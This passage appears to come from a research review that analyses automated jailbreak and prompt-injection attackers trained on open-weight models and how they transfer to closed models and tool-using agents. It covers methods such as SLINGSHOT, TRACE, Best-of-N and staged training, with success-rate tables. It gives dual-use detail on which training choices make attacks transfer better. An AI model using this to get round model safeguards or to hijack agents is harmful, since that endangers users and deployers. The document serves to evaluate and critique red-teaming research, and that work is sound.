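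Burzyński and colleagues isolated one half of this by making versions of Gemma that differ only in how readily they refuse. They trained attackers on the easiest version first and moved them to a harder one after each success. With several small steps, the attackers usually reached the original Gemma and learned to defeat it. Their success rate dropped at each step, then recovered with more training. With only one halfway version, all three attackers learned to defeat it but then failed against the original, even though the two targets were nearly the same model and much more alike than GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.

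This is a problem for anyone who wants to train an attacker on open-weight models and use it against closed ones, because open-weight models are usually easier targets. Davies puts the difference at a factor of 15. Given that difference, the top three rows of Transluce's table are the surprising ones, because training on a fairly permissive model was enough.

### Best-of-N and the cost

Transluce compared its attackers with Best-of-N jailbreaking, which involves no training. The method resends the same request with small random changes to the text until one version works. The comparison allowed 32 attempts.

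That is a small number for this method. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, used up to 10,000 attempts per request, and reached 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that the success rate after $N$ attempts roughly follows

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = a N^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model. With 100 attempts the rates were 50% and 41%. A curve through those points gives about 34% on GPT-4o and 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 32 attempts, well under half of what the method eventually achieves. A trained attacker that leads at 32 attempts could therefore lose much of its lead at 10,000.

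Which number is fair depends on what limits the attacker. Hughes and colleagues' method makes all its attempts on the closed model, while a trained attacker makes most of its attempts in private. In Burzyński and colleagues' runs on gpt-oss-120b, each attacker wrote about 51,000 practice prompts before its evaluation. A limit of 32 is reasonable if attempts on the closed model are scarce, but if the limit is total computation, the comparison should include the practice prompts too.

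Neither training an attacker nor using Best-of-N is expensive. Burzyński and colleagues spent about $200 on each run that covered several tasks, using an attacker with 9 billion parameters. Transluce's batches were four times as large, which would raise the cost, but its practice model was smaller. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of Best-of-N with 100 attempts on GPT-4o at $9. Training is a one-time cost, however, and the trained attacker can then write new prompts for almost nothing.

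The zeros in the table, such as the one for Opus 4.1, show that this attacker failed, but not that the models are secure. Circuit breakers stopped AmpleGCG-Plus almost completely, but Hughes and colleagues used Best-of-N with up to 10,000 attempts per request and succeeded on 52% of requests to a Llama 3 model with the same kind of defence. Davies reports that the institute's testers eventually found jailbreaks for every system they examined.

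### Training and testing on the same tasks

The same 48 tasks were used for both training and evaluation. This hardly matters for assessing the risk of a particular misuse, because a real attacker would also train on the request they wanted answered. But it limits what the results show about transfer. After training on a task many times, an attacker model may produce just one good prompt for it. Sending that prompt to Gemini is little different from replaying a fixed jailbreak, and doesn't show that the model can write a new one for a new goal. This concern is realistic, because in one of Burzyński and colleagues' settings, two of three attackers ended up with almost no variety in their prompts.

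Attackers trained with the bound had success rates of 60% and 63% on 39 tasks they had not practised, so they had learned more than a list of prompts. But those tasks came from the same three families as the training tasks, and the targets were the open-weight models that the attackers had trained on. Neither experiment tested attackers on a new task and a new closed model at once, which is a harder problem.

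### One judge for training and scoring

The same judge supplied the training reward and determined the final success rates. The formula for judge errors in the first section treats the false-positive rate as a fixed property of the judge and the target. But training can raise this rate, because an answer that the judge wrongly counts as a success earns the same reward as a real one.

Errors of this kind can't easily explain the highest rates. For a true rate of 50% on Gemini 2.5 Pro to appear as 89%, the judge would have to wrongly pass 78% of the failed attempts, even if it correctly passed every successful one. Smaller distortions are quite possible. Burzyński and colleagues, who also used one judge for both purposes, had five other models rescore 1,024 attempts. In 78% to 90% of cases, the other judges agreed with the original on whether an attempt had succeeded. The original judge agreed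 with itself 93% of the time.

Most of the other judges were more lenient than the original on answers from Gemma, but all of them were stricter on answers from gpt-oss-120b. The original judge was itself gpt-oss-120b, so it may have been biased toward its own answers. The choice of judge can therefore change the ranking of targets, but the differences between judges are too small to close a gap as large as the one between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-main.

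The reported success rate depends at least as much on how complete an answer must be to count. Burzyński and colleagues' judge checks for six kinds of practical detail and counts an attempt as successful only if all six are present. On one task, their attacker got Gemma to give at least one of the six in 98% of attempts, at least four in 79%, and all six in 0.4%.

Detailed answers can also be wrong, and Transluce only spot-checked their accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether jailbroken models give worse answers. In his interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave described work from ETH Zurich in which jailbreaking reduced a model's accuracy by up to 92%. The researchers had trained that model to refuse mathematics so that they could check its answers. He also cited newer work from Anthropic in which the loss of accuracy nearly disappeared in recent models, and concluded that nobody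 should rely on that loss for safety.

Language models are not a good substitute for expert checking here. When the strictest of Burzyński and colleagues' extra judges overturned a success, it was usually because it rated the procedure in the answer as not real. Whether the procedure was real was also among the points on which the original judge's own ratings were least consistent. Transluce's percentages are best read as how often closed models gave detailed answers that they should have refused. The share of those answers that would work is unknown.

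## An attacker trained on Qwen against agents that use tools

SLINGSHOT, which Nellessen and Kachman of Radboud University presented in February 2026, tries to get an AI agent to carry out a forbidden action, whereas the attackers in the earlier sections try to get a model to write something. The attacker is a small language model with no tools of its own, and it talks to an agent that can send email, make payments or read company files. It trained against one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B. Nellessen and Kachman then tried it on eleven targets it had not seen, using tasks that were also new to it. Transluce had not tested that combination.

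Nellessen and Kachman call this a tag-along attack, because the attacker uses the agent's permissions. It is a jailbreak rather than a prompt injection, because the attacker writes to the agent directly, as a user would. An agent that deals with outsiders, or with other people's agents, has to read such messages to do its job, so it can't protect itself by refusing all contact.

### Checking what the agent did

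SLINGSHOT runs inside AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for testing agents. AgentDojo has four sets of applications, which cover office work, team chat, banking and travel (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *AgentDojo*). The software records every message, balance and booking, and this record is called the state of the environment. Each attacker goal comes with a short program that compares the state before and after the agent acts, and the program always gives the same verdict for the same record. If the goal is a payment to a certain account, for example, the program looks for that payment.

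Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an attack that takes over the agent might also take over the judge. Judges also make ordinary mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judge models with human labels on answers to plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, and found them on average only slightly better than chance. This result overstates how bad judges are in general, because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, which leaves out obvious refusals. But the answers marked as harmful are the ones counted in a reported success rate.

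SLINGSHOT does use a judge model in training, to flag refusals and rate the quality of each attempt. The ratings give the attacker something to learn from when its attempts fail. In a run without them, the final success rate was 58.5% instead of 67.0%. In Transluce's experiment, an attacker could have raised its reported success rate by learning to score well with the judge. SLINGSHOT's attacker could also learn to do this, but its reported success rate would not rise, because it depends only on the state of the environment.

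The state check can show that an action happened, but not that the agent should have refused. For example, one of AgentDojo's original attacker goals is to book an expensive hotel, which is harmful only if the user didn't ask for it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that AgentDojo also runs attacker goals as ordinary user requests, to confirm that an agent can achieve them. SLINGSHOT's attacker takes the user's role, so a plain request from it looks a lot like that feasibility check.

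The action is forbidden largely by the agent's instructions. In the transfer tests, the agent was told to make security a top priority, treat messages as potentially malicious, and refuse to send out sensitive data unless the request was clearly legitimate. Two well-behaved models could disagree about which requests are clearly legitimate.

### Results against the Qwen agent

To choose the tasks, Nellessen and Kachman had an untrained attacker try each one 100 times against the Qwen agent. The test set contains the 41 tasks on which between 1% and 6% of attempts succeeded and the agent explicitly refused in more than 80% of the failures. They used another 70 tasks, on which the untrained attacker did somewhat better, for training. The condition on refusals excludes tasks that the agent fails because it makes mistakes. The test set also leaves out any task on which all 100 attempts failed,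 so the hardest ones may be missing.

Two untrained baselines use the attacker's starting model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one, the model gets its goal but no advice on how to achieve it, which amounts to a plain request. In the other, the model gets the same instructions as SLINGSHOT, which tell it to act as an attacker and to use trickery where that helps. Against the Qwen agent, plain requests succeeded 0.5% of the time, the prompted attacker 1.7%, and SLINGSHOT 67.0%.

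The selection rule guaranteed low baselines here because it kept only tasks that had nearly always failed. But it can't explain the 65-point rise, since measuring such tasks again might add only a point or two by chance.

Training also changed how successes were distributed across tasks. With ten attempts per task, the prompted attacker succeeded at least once on 15.0% of tasks, close to the 16% expected from independent attempts with a 1.7% chance each. SLINGSHOT succeeded at least once on 80.4%. If it had a 67% chance on every task, it would almost never fail all ten attempts. So it must work more than four times out of five on roughly eight tasks in ten, and hardly at all on the other two. SALSA's suffixes, by contrast, had a small chance of success almost everywhere.

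The attacker learned short, command-like phrasing rather than the social engineering Nellessen and Kachman had expected. An attacker that could send up to three messages reached a best success rate of 77.4% during training, compared with 73.1% for one limited to a single message, so longer conversations evidently added little. The prompts are readable, but they make no argument, so their success is not evidence that persuasion transfers.

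### How much of the transfer came from training

In the transfer tests, the attacker could send one message per attempt and made 100 attempts at each of the 41 tasks. The last two columns show SLINGSHOT's success rate minus each baseline's, in percentage points.

| Target | Plain request | Prompted attacker | SLINGSHOT | Gain over plain request | Gain over prompted attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
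| Qwen2.5-32B (training target) | 0.5% | 1.7% | 67.0% | +66.5 | +65.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% | +31.7 | +48.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% | +15.3 | +27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2% | 26.8% | 45.4% | +18.2 | +18.6 |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 20.0% | 8.0% | 39.2% | +19.2 | +31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.1% | 0.5% | 19.3% | +17.2 | +18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.4% | 3.3% | 14.4% | +5.0 | +11.1 |
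| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 0.6% | 11.5% | +11.1 | +10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4% | 2.1% | 5.6% | +5.2 | +3.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not available | 3.3% | 1.0% | not available | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% | −2.1 | −2.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0 | −1.2 |

Gemini carried out the action in 40.7% of plain requests and 56.0% of attacks, a gain of 15.3 points. That is only 23% of the gain on Qwen, the training target, even though Gemini's raw success rate under attack is 84% of Qwen's. DeepSeek has almost the same raw rate as Gemini but twice the gain over a plain request.

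The prompted attacker and SLINGSHOT have the same instructions and differ only in their weights, so the last column is the gain from training as the first section defined it. The plain request shows what somebody gets by just asking. On several targets, the instructions to trick the agent made the untrained model less successful than a plain request. DeepSeek refused the prompted attacker less often than it refused plain requests (48% against 65%), but it also did what the attacker wanted far less often. In more than 40% of the prompted attacker's attempts, DeepSeek neither refused nor carried out the action. The untrained model probably spent its one message on a pretext and never asked clearly for the action it needed. Some of SLINGSHOT's gain over this baseline is therefore just the ability to ask properly. The plain request is the better comparison for judging how much danger the training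 added on targets like DeepSeek and Gemini.

Refusals followed the same pattern. Compared with plain requests, SLINGSHOT cut DeepSeek's refusals from 65% of attempts to 15%, and Gemini's from 38% to 30%. So what the attacker learned from Qwen helps it get past DeepSeek's refusals much more than Gemini's. The refusal counts come from the judge model, so they are less certain than the success rates.

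The gain on Gemini is also statistically uncertain, because the 95% intervals for plain requests (28% to 54%) and SLINGSHOT (44% to 67%) overlap. A task-by-task comparison would be more precise, since both attackers faced the same 41 tasks. For DeepSeek, the intervals are far apart. An attacker who can retry also has little need for SLINGSHOT against Gemini, since ten plain requests per task succeeded at least once on 58% of tasks, compared with 56% for a single SLINGSHOT attempt.

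### Tasks chosen for one model

The high baseline on Gemini isn't very surprising, because Nellessen and Kachman chose the 41 tasks that the Qwen agent refused. Nobody checked whether Gemini would refuse them too, and evidently it often didn't. A plain request worked at least once in ten attempts on a little over half of the tasks, and on most of those it worked more than half the time. SLINGSHOT does not overcome any safeguard when it succeeds on one of these tasks.

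This task selection makes it unfair to compare the first row of the table with the others. It maximized the gain on Qwen by removing every task on which Qwen complied readily. It also diluted the gain on Gemini, because many of the remaining tasks left almost no room for improvement. A proper test would select tasks for each target based on that target's own refusals.

The existing figures allow a rough estimate. Gemini resisted about 17 of the 41 tasks when each was requested plainly ten times, and seven or eight fewer when SLINGSHOT made ten attempts at each. For DeepSeek, the number fell by about 18, from 26. The attack therefore transfers to Gemini to some extent, perhaps on fewer than half of the tasks that Gemini would resist if asked plainly. That is lower than 56%, but still notable for a 7-billion-parameter attacker that trained for about 39 hours on four GPUs without querying Gemini.

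For three targets the gain is zero or negative. GPT-5 Nano refused 85% of plain requests and 99% of SLINGSHOT's, and Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rate rose from 94% to more than 99%. Whatever gets the Qwen agent to comply seems to make these two models refuse more often. The success rates are so low to begin with that a change of two points means little, but the refusals leave little doubt that the attack failed.

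Nellessen and Kachman group Llama 4 Maverick with the safety-conscious models, but it refused only 30% of SLINGSHOT's attempts and carried out 1% of them. In the remaining 69%, it failed for some other reason, such as misreading the request or misusing the tools. Debenedetti and colleagues found a similar pattern with prompt injection, where weaker agents often look safe because they can't complete the attacker's task even after the attack has diverted them. Maverick's 1% rate is therefore weak evidence of how good its safeguards are.

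All three closed models are small and cheap compared with their makers' other models, and Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024. We can't infer from these results how SLINGSHOT would do against the largest closed models of 2026.

Attacking models related to the training target didn't help much either. SLINGSHOT succeeded less often on the 14-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 than on DeepSeek, which a different company makes. Nellessen and Kachman suspect that success depends on whether developers used similar data and methods for safety training.

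### Did hardening a model make it easier to attack?

SLINGSHOT succeeded 39.2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training against prompt injection, compared with 11.5% against the ordinary Llama. Nellessen and Kachman conclude that training a model hard against one kind of attack may weaken its general safety, though they say this needs broader testing.

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) started with harmless instructions that came with data, such as a text to work on. They inserted an unrelated instruction into the data and trained the model to prefer an answer that follows the user and ignores the insertion. The model can tell the user's instruction from the inserted one because the software puts untrusted data in a separate, labelled part of the input. When *INFUSE* (2026) tested hidden instructions, the threat the method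 was made for, attacks succeeded less than half as often on the hardened 8-billion-parameter model as on the unhardened one.

SLINGSHOT's attacker writes as the user instead of hiding instructions in data. Nellessen and Kachman did not use the separate input for untrusted text, because many real deployments don't. Chen and colleagues assume an honest user and explicitly exclude jailbreaks. So there was no reason to expect the hardening to stop SLINGSHOT, but it is unclear why the hardened model did worse than the original.

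Most of the difference between the two models existed before any attacker was trained. Plain requests succeeded 20.0% of the time on Meta-SecAlign, the hardened model, and 0.4% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, the original. That is 19.6 of the 27.7 points that separate the models under SLINGSHOT's attack. Training the attacker added 19.2 points on Meta-SecAlign and 11.1 on Llama, but the relative increase was larger on Llama, where the success rate rose almost thirtyfold while it roughly doubled on Meta-SecAlign. The figures suggest that the hardened model was more likely to comply with these requests from anyone. Whether it was also especially vulnerable to a trained attacker depends on the measure, and its extra gain looks considerably larger when the baseline is the prompted attacker instead of plain requests.

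The 0.4% figure is slightly suspect because all the plain-request results for Llama 3.1 8B, including the confidence intervals, are identical to those for Llama 3.1 70B. One set may be a copying error. The original 8B model probably did resist these requests, since the prompted attacker's separate result against it, 0.6%, is also very low. But the exact size of the gap is unreliable.

A simpler explanation than a trade-off between defences is that further training on harmless material can weaken a model's refusals, whatever the training is for. *RefusalGuard* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, the same base model, on school mathematics problems and found that its safety dropped substantially. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that such training disrupts the internal mechanism that steers harmful requests toward a refusal. Chen and colleagues' training data contained no harmful requests,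 so the training never rewarded the model for refusing one. If this explanation is right, training on mathematics might have done the same damage as training to ignore injections.

One result is evidence that Meta-SecAlign does not make models less safe in general. In *Know Thy Enemy*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the older Llama 3 8B and tested it on harmful requests made with jailbreak techniques. The hardened model resisted 79.4% of them, compared with 49.9% for the undefended one. SLINGSHOT used a different base model and tested targets that act through tools, so the two results can both be right. Together they suggest that the effect of the hardening depends a good deal on the kind of misbehaviour tested.

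The hardened model, Meta-SecAlign, may also have been better at completing tasks. When Llama 3.1 8B did not refuse SLINGSHOT, it completed the action about 28% of the time, compared with about 48% for Meta-SecAlign. Chen and colleagues found a similar improvement in a 70-billion-parameter Llama, whose success on ordinary AgentDojo tasks rose from 60% to 84% after hardening, apparently because it stopped leaving out tool calls or repeating them endlessly. They did not see such a rise in the other models they tested, so this may not apply to the 8B version. Greater competence can't fully explain the difference between the two 8B models, because refusals of plain requests also fell, from 88% to 61%.

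A fairly cheap experiment would distinguish between these explanations. Someone could train Llama 3.1 8B on Chen and colleagues' data with the inserted instructions removed, then send it the same plain requests. If it complied about as often as Meta-SecAlign, the cause would be further training on harmless data, not the defence against injection.

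## How the choice of open-weight training target changes transfer

SLINGSHOT trained against one Qwen model, so its results can't show whether a different training target would have produced an attacker that transfers better. Two papers from 2026 compared attackers trained against different open-weight models. These attackers hold conversations of up to five messages instead of sending a single prompt. In both papers, attackers trained against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a fairly resistant model, did well against models they hadn't seen. One of the papers proposes that training against harder targets produces more general attacks. This is plausible, but the published averages make the evidence look stronger than it is.

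### What TRACE's averages cover

The rule comes from *Not All Turns Matter*, which presents a method called TRACE. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and two universities used it to train three copies of a small attacker model, Qwen2.5-3B (3 billion parameters), one each against Qwen2.5-7B, gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B. They then tested each copy on all three models with 414 requests from three benchmarks. The training requests came from a different collection, though the researchers monitored training with 200 separate requests from one of the three benchmarks.

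The attacker trained on Qwen averaged 90.94% on Qwen and 42.05% on other models. The one trained on gpt-oss-20b averaged 80.08% on its own target and 71.95% on others, and the one trained on Llama averaged 78.43% and 69.10%. The paper's explanation is that an attacker learns a narrow set of weaknesses from a weakly guarded model, while a well-guarded one gives more informative feedback.

The average for the training target combines three success rates, one per benchmark, and the average for "elsewhere" combines six because it covers two models. All benchmarks have equal weight, although they range from 55 to 200 requests. A conversation counts as a success if the judge scores any of the target's replies as harmful enough, so the attacker gets up to five chances per conversation.

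The trouble is that "elsewhere" means different models for each attacker. A rough way to write the success of an attacker trained on $T$ against an unseen target $T'$ is

$$J_{T'}(\theta_T) \approx a_T + b_{T'}$$

where $a_T$ is how general an attacker becomes by training on $T$, and $b_{T'}$ is how easy the unseen target is. According to the proposed rule, $a_T$ is larger for harder training targets. But an average over unseen targets also contains $b_{T'}$. Qwen is the easiest of the three models, and it raises the "elsewhere" average of every attacker except the one trained on it. So a rival reading is that $a_T$ hardly varies and that every trained attacker does well on Qwen.

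Comparing two attackers on the same unseen target cancels $b_{T'}$. The table gives the average over the three benchmarks for each pair of models, with an attacker's own training targets in italics.

| Attacker trained on | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained baseline) | 43.0% | 20.8% | 23.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | *90.9%* | 42.9% | 41.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.5% | *80.1%* | 57.4% |
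| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.0% | 51.2% | *78.4%* |
| gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B | 89.6% | *84.3%* | *87.4%* |

The attackers trained only on gpt-oss-20b or only on Llama both reached 87% on Qwen, where even the untrained attacker reached 43%. On Llama, the only model new to both the gpt-oss-trained and Qwen-trained attackers, the gpt-oss-trained attacker leads by 16 points, compared with 30 in the headline averages. On gpt-oss-20b, the Llama-trained attacker leads the Qwen-trained one by 8 points, compared with 27 in the headline averages. Nearly half of the first headline gap and more than two-thirds of the second therefore came from differences in which models were averaged.

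The remaining leads do fit the rule. But the paper's confidence intervals cover variation among test requests and attempts, not among training runs, which varied widely in Burzyński and colleagues' experiments. One TRACE run against Qwen takes about four hours on four GPUs, so repeating the runs would have been practical.

### A change to the reward had a larger effect

TRACE's reward includes an optional penalty that applies whenever the target refuses. The Qwen-trained attacker succeeded on gpt-oss 41.4% of the time with the penalty and 66.2% without it. This 25-point difference is larger than either of the leads that remain for the choice of training target. On Qwen itself, the penalty raised success slightly, from 88.5% to 92.1%.

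The researchers found the same trade-off with an attacker trained on Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B. Its success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro was 31% with the refusal penalty and 70% without it. A plausible reason is that each model has its own threshold for refusing. An attacker that loses reward for every refusal learns its training target's threshold, which is of little use against a model with a different one.

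The penalty complicates the comparison between training targets because readers can't tell whether all three single-target attackers had the same reward. The Qwen-trained attacker in the table evidently had the penalty, since its results on Qwen match the penalized version's to the last decimal. The other two attackers' results don't match any version that the paper reports elsewhere. Without the penalty, the Qwen-trained attacker scores 66.2% on gpt-oss, well above the Llama-trained attacker's 51.2%. If the Llama-trained attacker also had the penalty, removing it might restore its lead. Otherwise, Qwen produced the better attacker despite being the easier training target.

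### What happens when the two targets trade places

*MJ* (Park, Park et al., 2026) trains conversational attackers based on Qwen3-4B, some against Llama 3.1 8B and others against gpt-oss-20b. Unlike TRACE, it uses one judge for the training reward and a different one for the main results. When measuring success rates, it allows three conversations per request, which gives the attacker up to 15 chances.

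At first sight, the results seem to strongly favour training on the harder target, gpt-oss-20b. Attackers trained on Llama succeeded on between 14% and 29% of requests to gpt-oss-20b, depending on the version of the learning rule. Attackers trained on gpt-oss-20b averaged between 96% and 99% over four unseen models, including Llama. Their success rate on Llama must therefore have been at least 83%, even if they succeeded on every request to the other three.

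But swapping the training and test models changes both terms in the formula above. The gpt-oss-trained attacker faced an easier test, which is enough to explain why it did better, even if its attacks were no more general. A fair test needs models that neither attacker trained on, such as Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The Llama-trained attackers already averaged about 98% on these three under the two main versions of the learning rule, which leaves little room for a harder training target to show an advantage. The experiment therefore shows that training on Llama was not enough for an attacker to work well against gpt-oss-20b, but not that training on gpt-oss-20b makes an attacker more general.

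Comparing models within the Llama-trained group is more informative. Park and colleagues tried four versions of the learning rule, which differ in how they divide credit for a success among the attacker's messages. The table lists them in order of success on Llama.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B (training target) | Qwen, Gemma and Mistral | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.6% | 87.9% | 28.8% |
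| B | 95.9% | 96.6% | 29.1% |
| C | 97.3% | 98.1% | 21.5% |
| D | 97.8% | 98.4% | 14.2% |

The versions that did better on Llama also did better on the three permissive unseen models. On gpt-oss-20b the order is nearly reversed, and the version that did best on Llama did worst. This resembles the effect of TRACE's refusal penalty. Improving an attacker against an easy training target seems to help against other easy models, but beyond some point it may hurt against a resistant one. With four versions, this evidence is only suggestive.

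The lowest rate may be due entirely to judging errors. A judge that mistook 1% of harmless replies for successes, independently each time, would report at least one success in 14% of sets of 15 harmless replies. The choice of judge also affects the rate much more on gpt-oss-20b than on the other models. Version D's rate on gpt-oss-20b was 14% with the main judge and 13% with a second, but 28% with the judge that had supplied its training reward. On the other models, all three judges gave rates above 94%.

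The two papers also report different success rates against gpt-oss-20b. On requests from HarmBench, a benchmark both papers use, TRACE's attacker trained against Llama succeeded 50% of the time in a single conversation. Park and colleagues' version D, trained against the same Llama model, succeeded 11% of the time in three conversations. Even TRACE's untrained attacker did better than version D, reaching 42% in three conversations.

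One possible cause is that TRACE ran gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, which may have made it easier to attack. Park and colleagues' attacker may also have picked up habits from training against Llama that gpt-oss-20b recognises and refuses. In either case, how hard a model is to attack depends on its configuration and on the attacker, so a ranking from one paper may not hold in another.

The three models differ in more than difficulty. They come from different developers, and gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers, while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B don't. If training on gpt-oss-20b does produce better attackers, the cause could be practice against a reasoning model rather than its difficulty. Comparing versions of a single model that differ only in how readily they refuse would separate these explanations. Burzyński and colleagues made such versions of Gemma for staged training, and testing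 attackers trained on each version against the same unseen models would test the rule directly.

### Training on two targets at once

TRACE also trained one attacker on gpt-oss-20b and Llama together. This attacker scored 89.6% on Qwen, the only one of the three open-weight models it had not trained on, which is about 3 points higher than the attackers trained on just gpt-oss-20b or just Llama. (The paper's transfer table swaps this attacker's averages for training and unseen targets.) TRACE also left out the refusal penalty for this attacker, so even the 3-point gain may not come from the mixture.

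Training on both models helps more clearly when the attacker is tested on those same models. Attackers trained on only Llama or only gpt-oss-20b failed on the other model about half the time, while the mixed attacker succeeded on both more than 80% of the time. In the transfer table, the mixed attacker also beats each single-target attacker on the model that attacker was trained on, but this result depends on the judge. The table uses the same classifier that supplied the training reward. When GPT-4o judged the answers by a stricter standard, the mixed attacker's success rate fell to 69% on Llama and 77% on gpt-oss-20b, slightly below the rates of attackers trained on those models alone.

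The mixed attacker achieved the paper's best-known results on closed models, 96.7% on GPT-4o and 93.1% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For those results, it was allowed five conversations per request, and Llama Guard 4 judged success. The table instead gives success rates for one conversation on each of the 159 HarmBench requests, judged by the usual classifier.

| Closed model | Trained on gpt-oss-20b | Trained on Gemma 3 27B | Trained on gpt-oss-20b and Llama |
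|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 76.1% | not reported | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | not reported | 74.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not reported | 68.8% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not reported | 70.2% | 77.8% |

The mixed attacker's lead on the OpenAI models is 3 or 4 points, which could easily be chance. Its lead on the Gemini models is 8 to 11 points, although it had never trained on a Google model and the other attacker had. Training on a relative of the closed target was evidently not the best choice here. The table doesn't establish that two training targets are better than one, because it has no Gemini result for an attacker trained only on gpt-oss-20b. Transluce's attacker, trained only on that model, reached 89% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, though with different tasks and a different judge.

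Park and colleagues tested one of their gpt-oss-trained attackers, without further training, on GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It succeeded within three conversations on about 98% of requests to each model, averaged over three benchmarks and three judges. They didn't report results on these two models for a Llama-trained attacker or an untrained one, so we can't tell how much of the success is due to using gpt-oss-20b as the training target, or to training in general.

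Neither paper tested its attackers on Claude or GPT-5, where Transluce's gpt-oss-trained attackers mostly failed. The closed models they tested date from 2024 and 2025. The gpt-oss-20b results suggest that the choice of training target matters most for resistant models. If so, both papers lack measurements on the closed models where that choice would matter most.

### Do stronger attackers transfer better?

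Park and colleagues repeated their Llama training with Qwen2.5-3B, an older and slightly smaller attacker than Qwen3-4B. Under version D of the learning rule, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 88.8% on the three permissive unseen models, compared with 98.4% for Qwen3-4B. Under version C, the averages were 92.6% and 98.1%. Most of the difference came from Gemma 2, where Qwen3-4B did better by 19 points under version D and 15 under version C.

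This shows that the stronger attacker is better overall, but not that it transfers better, because it also did better on Llama, the training target, by 8 and 3 points. For both attackers, the average rate on unseen models was within about 1.5 points of the rate on Llama, so neither lost much by moving to new targets. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the two models differ by only a billion parameters and Qwen3 is a newer generation with different training, which probably matters more.

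The attackers that scored between 14% and 29% on gpt-oss-20b were all based on the stronger model, Qwen3-4B. A stronger attacker model therefore did not make up for an unsuitable training target.

Training the attacker seems to matter more than its size. TRACE also tested four methods that involve no training and use GPT-4o to plan or write the attack. None averaged more than 37% on Llama or gpt-oss-20b in the main results. The Qwen-trained attacker, which has only 3 billion parameters and transferred worst in the TRACE experiments, averaged 41% on Llama and 43% on gpt-oss-20b.

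### Fresh messages and fixed scripts

An attacker that reads each reply before writing its next message can adjust to an unseen target without changing its weights. Some evidence suggests that this helps. Park and colleagues compared version D with SEMA, an earlier trained attacker that plans the whole conversation in advance. Both were trained against Llama, and when only the last reply counted, both succeeded against it 71% of the time. On unseen models, version D averaged 57% and SEMA 44%. The comparison isn't equal, though, because SEMA ran on a weaker model, Qwen2.5-3B.

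Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) found in *ContextualJailbreak* that replayed prompts can transfer well to some closed models, even though they can't adjust to the new target. They used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters the most successful candidates, to find scripted conversations that work on gpt-oss-120b. Each script goes to the target as one input. They then replayed the 40 scripts that had drawn the most harmful answers, word for word, on five closed models.

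| Closed model | Scripts that worked, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36 |
| GPT-5 | 28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 |

These percentages aren't comparable with the rates for trained attackers. The researchers chose the scripts for their success on gpt-oss-120b, so requests on which the search did badly were less likely to be tested. An answer also counted as a success if it scored at least 4 ("nearly complete") on a 0-to-5 scale. Still, 28 of 40 on GPT-5 is high for fixed text. Transluce's attackers, which wrote new prompts after training on the smaller gpt-oss-20b, succeeded on the two GPT-5 models at most 6% of the time.

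The choice of tasks may explain much of that difference. Transluce's tasks covered only drugs, explosives and weapons, while Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues used 50 HarmBench requests that cover a wider range of harms. Showing that gpt-oss-120b is the better source model, or that scripts transfer better than trained attackers, would require running both attacks on the same requests.

*Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes another method that depends on an open-weight target for its reward. It trains a small program to choose among 17 kinds of rewriting, and a separate language model then rewrites the prompt. This isn't strictly a trained attacker, because the model that writes the prompts never changes.

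The reward comes from the target's attention weights, which determine how strongly each word influences the output. Of 100 attempts on Qwen3-8B, 42 succeeded, and the successes and failures showed different attention patterns on harmful words. The reward is higher the further a prompt's pattern lies on the successful side. Like Transluce's propensity bound, this reward can rise while the target is still refusing.

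Lin and colleagues report that the attack transferred to two closed reasoning models better than earlier methods did. They expected this because Qwen3-8B behaves much like other leading reasoning models, and they found similar attention patterns in two more open-weight models. By that reasoning, a good training target resembles the closed model, whether or not it is hard to attack. This conflicts with the rule about harder targets when the most resistant open-weight model works least like the closed one, and none of these four papers tests such a case.

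## An attacker trained in stages against GPT-5.6

In *Climbing the Hill*, published in September 2026, Yin, Jin and colleagues from Penn State and Purdue trained an attacker that often defeats two versions of GPT-5.6, after simpler training had failed completely. The study is about prompt injection, not jailbreaks.

This attacker trained only on closed models, so the study tests transfer to unseen targets, but not from open-weight models to closed ones. It is still relevant to anyone training an attacker on open-weight models, because it shows why training on an easy target can leave the attacker unable to learn anything from a hard one.

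### RL-Hammer and the step from Llama to closed models

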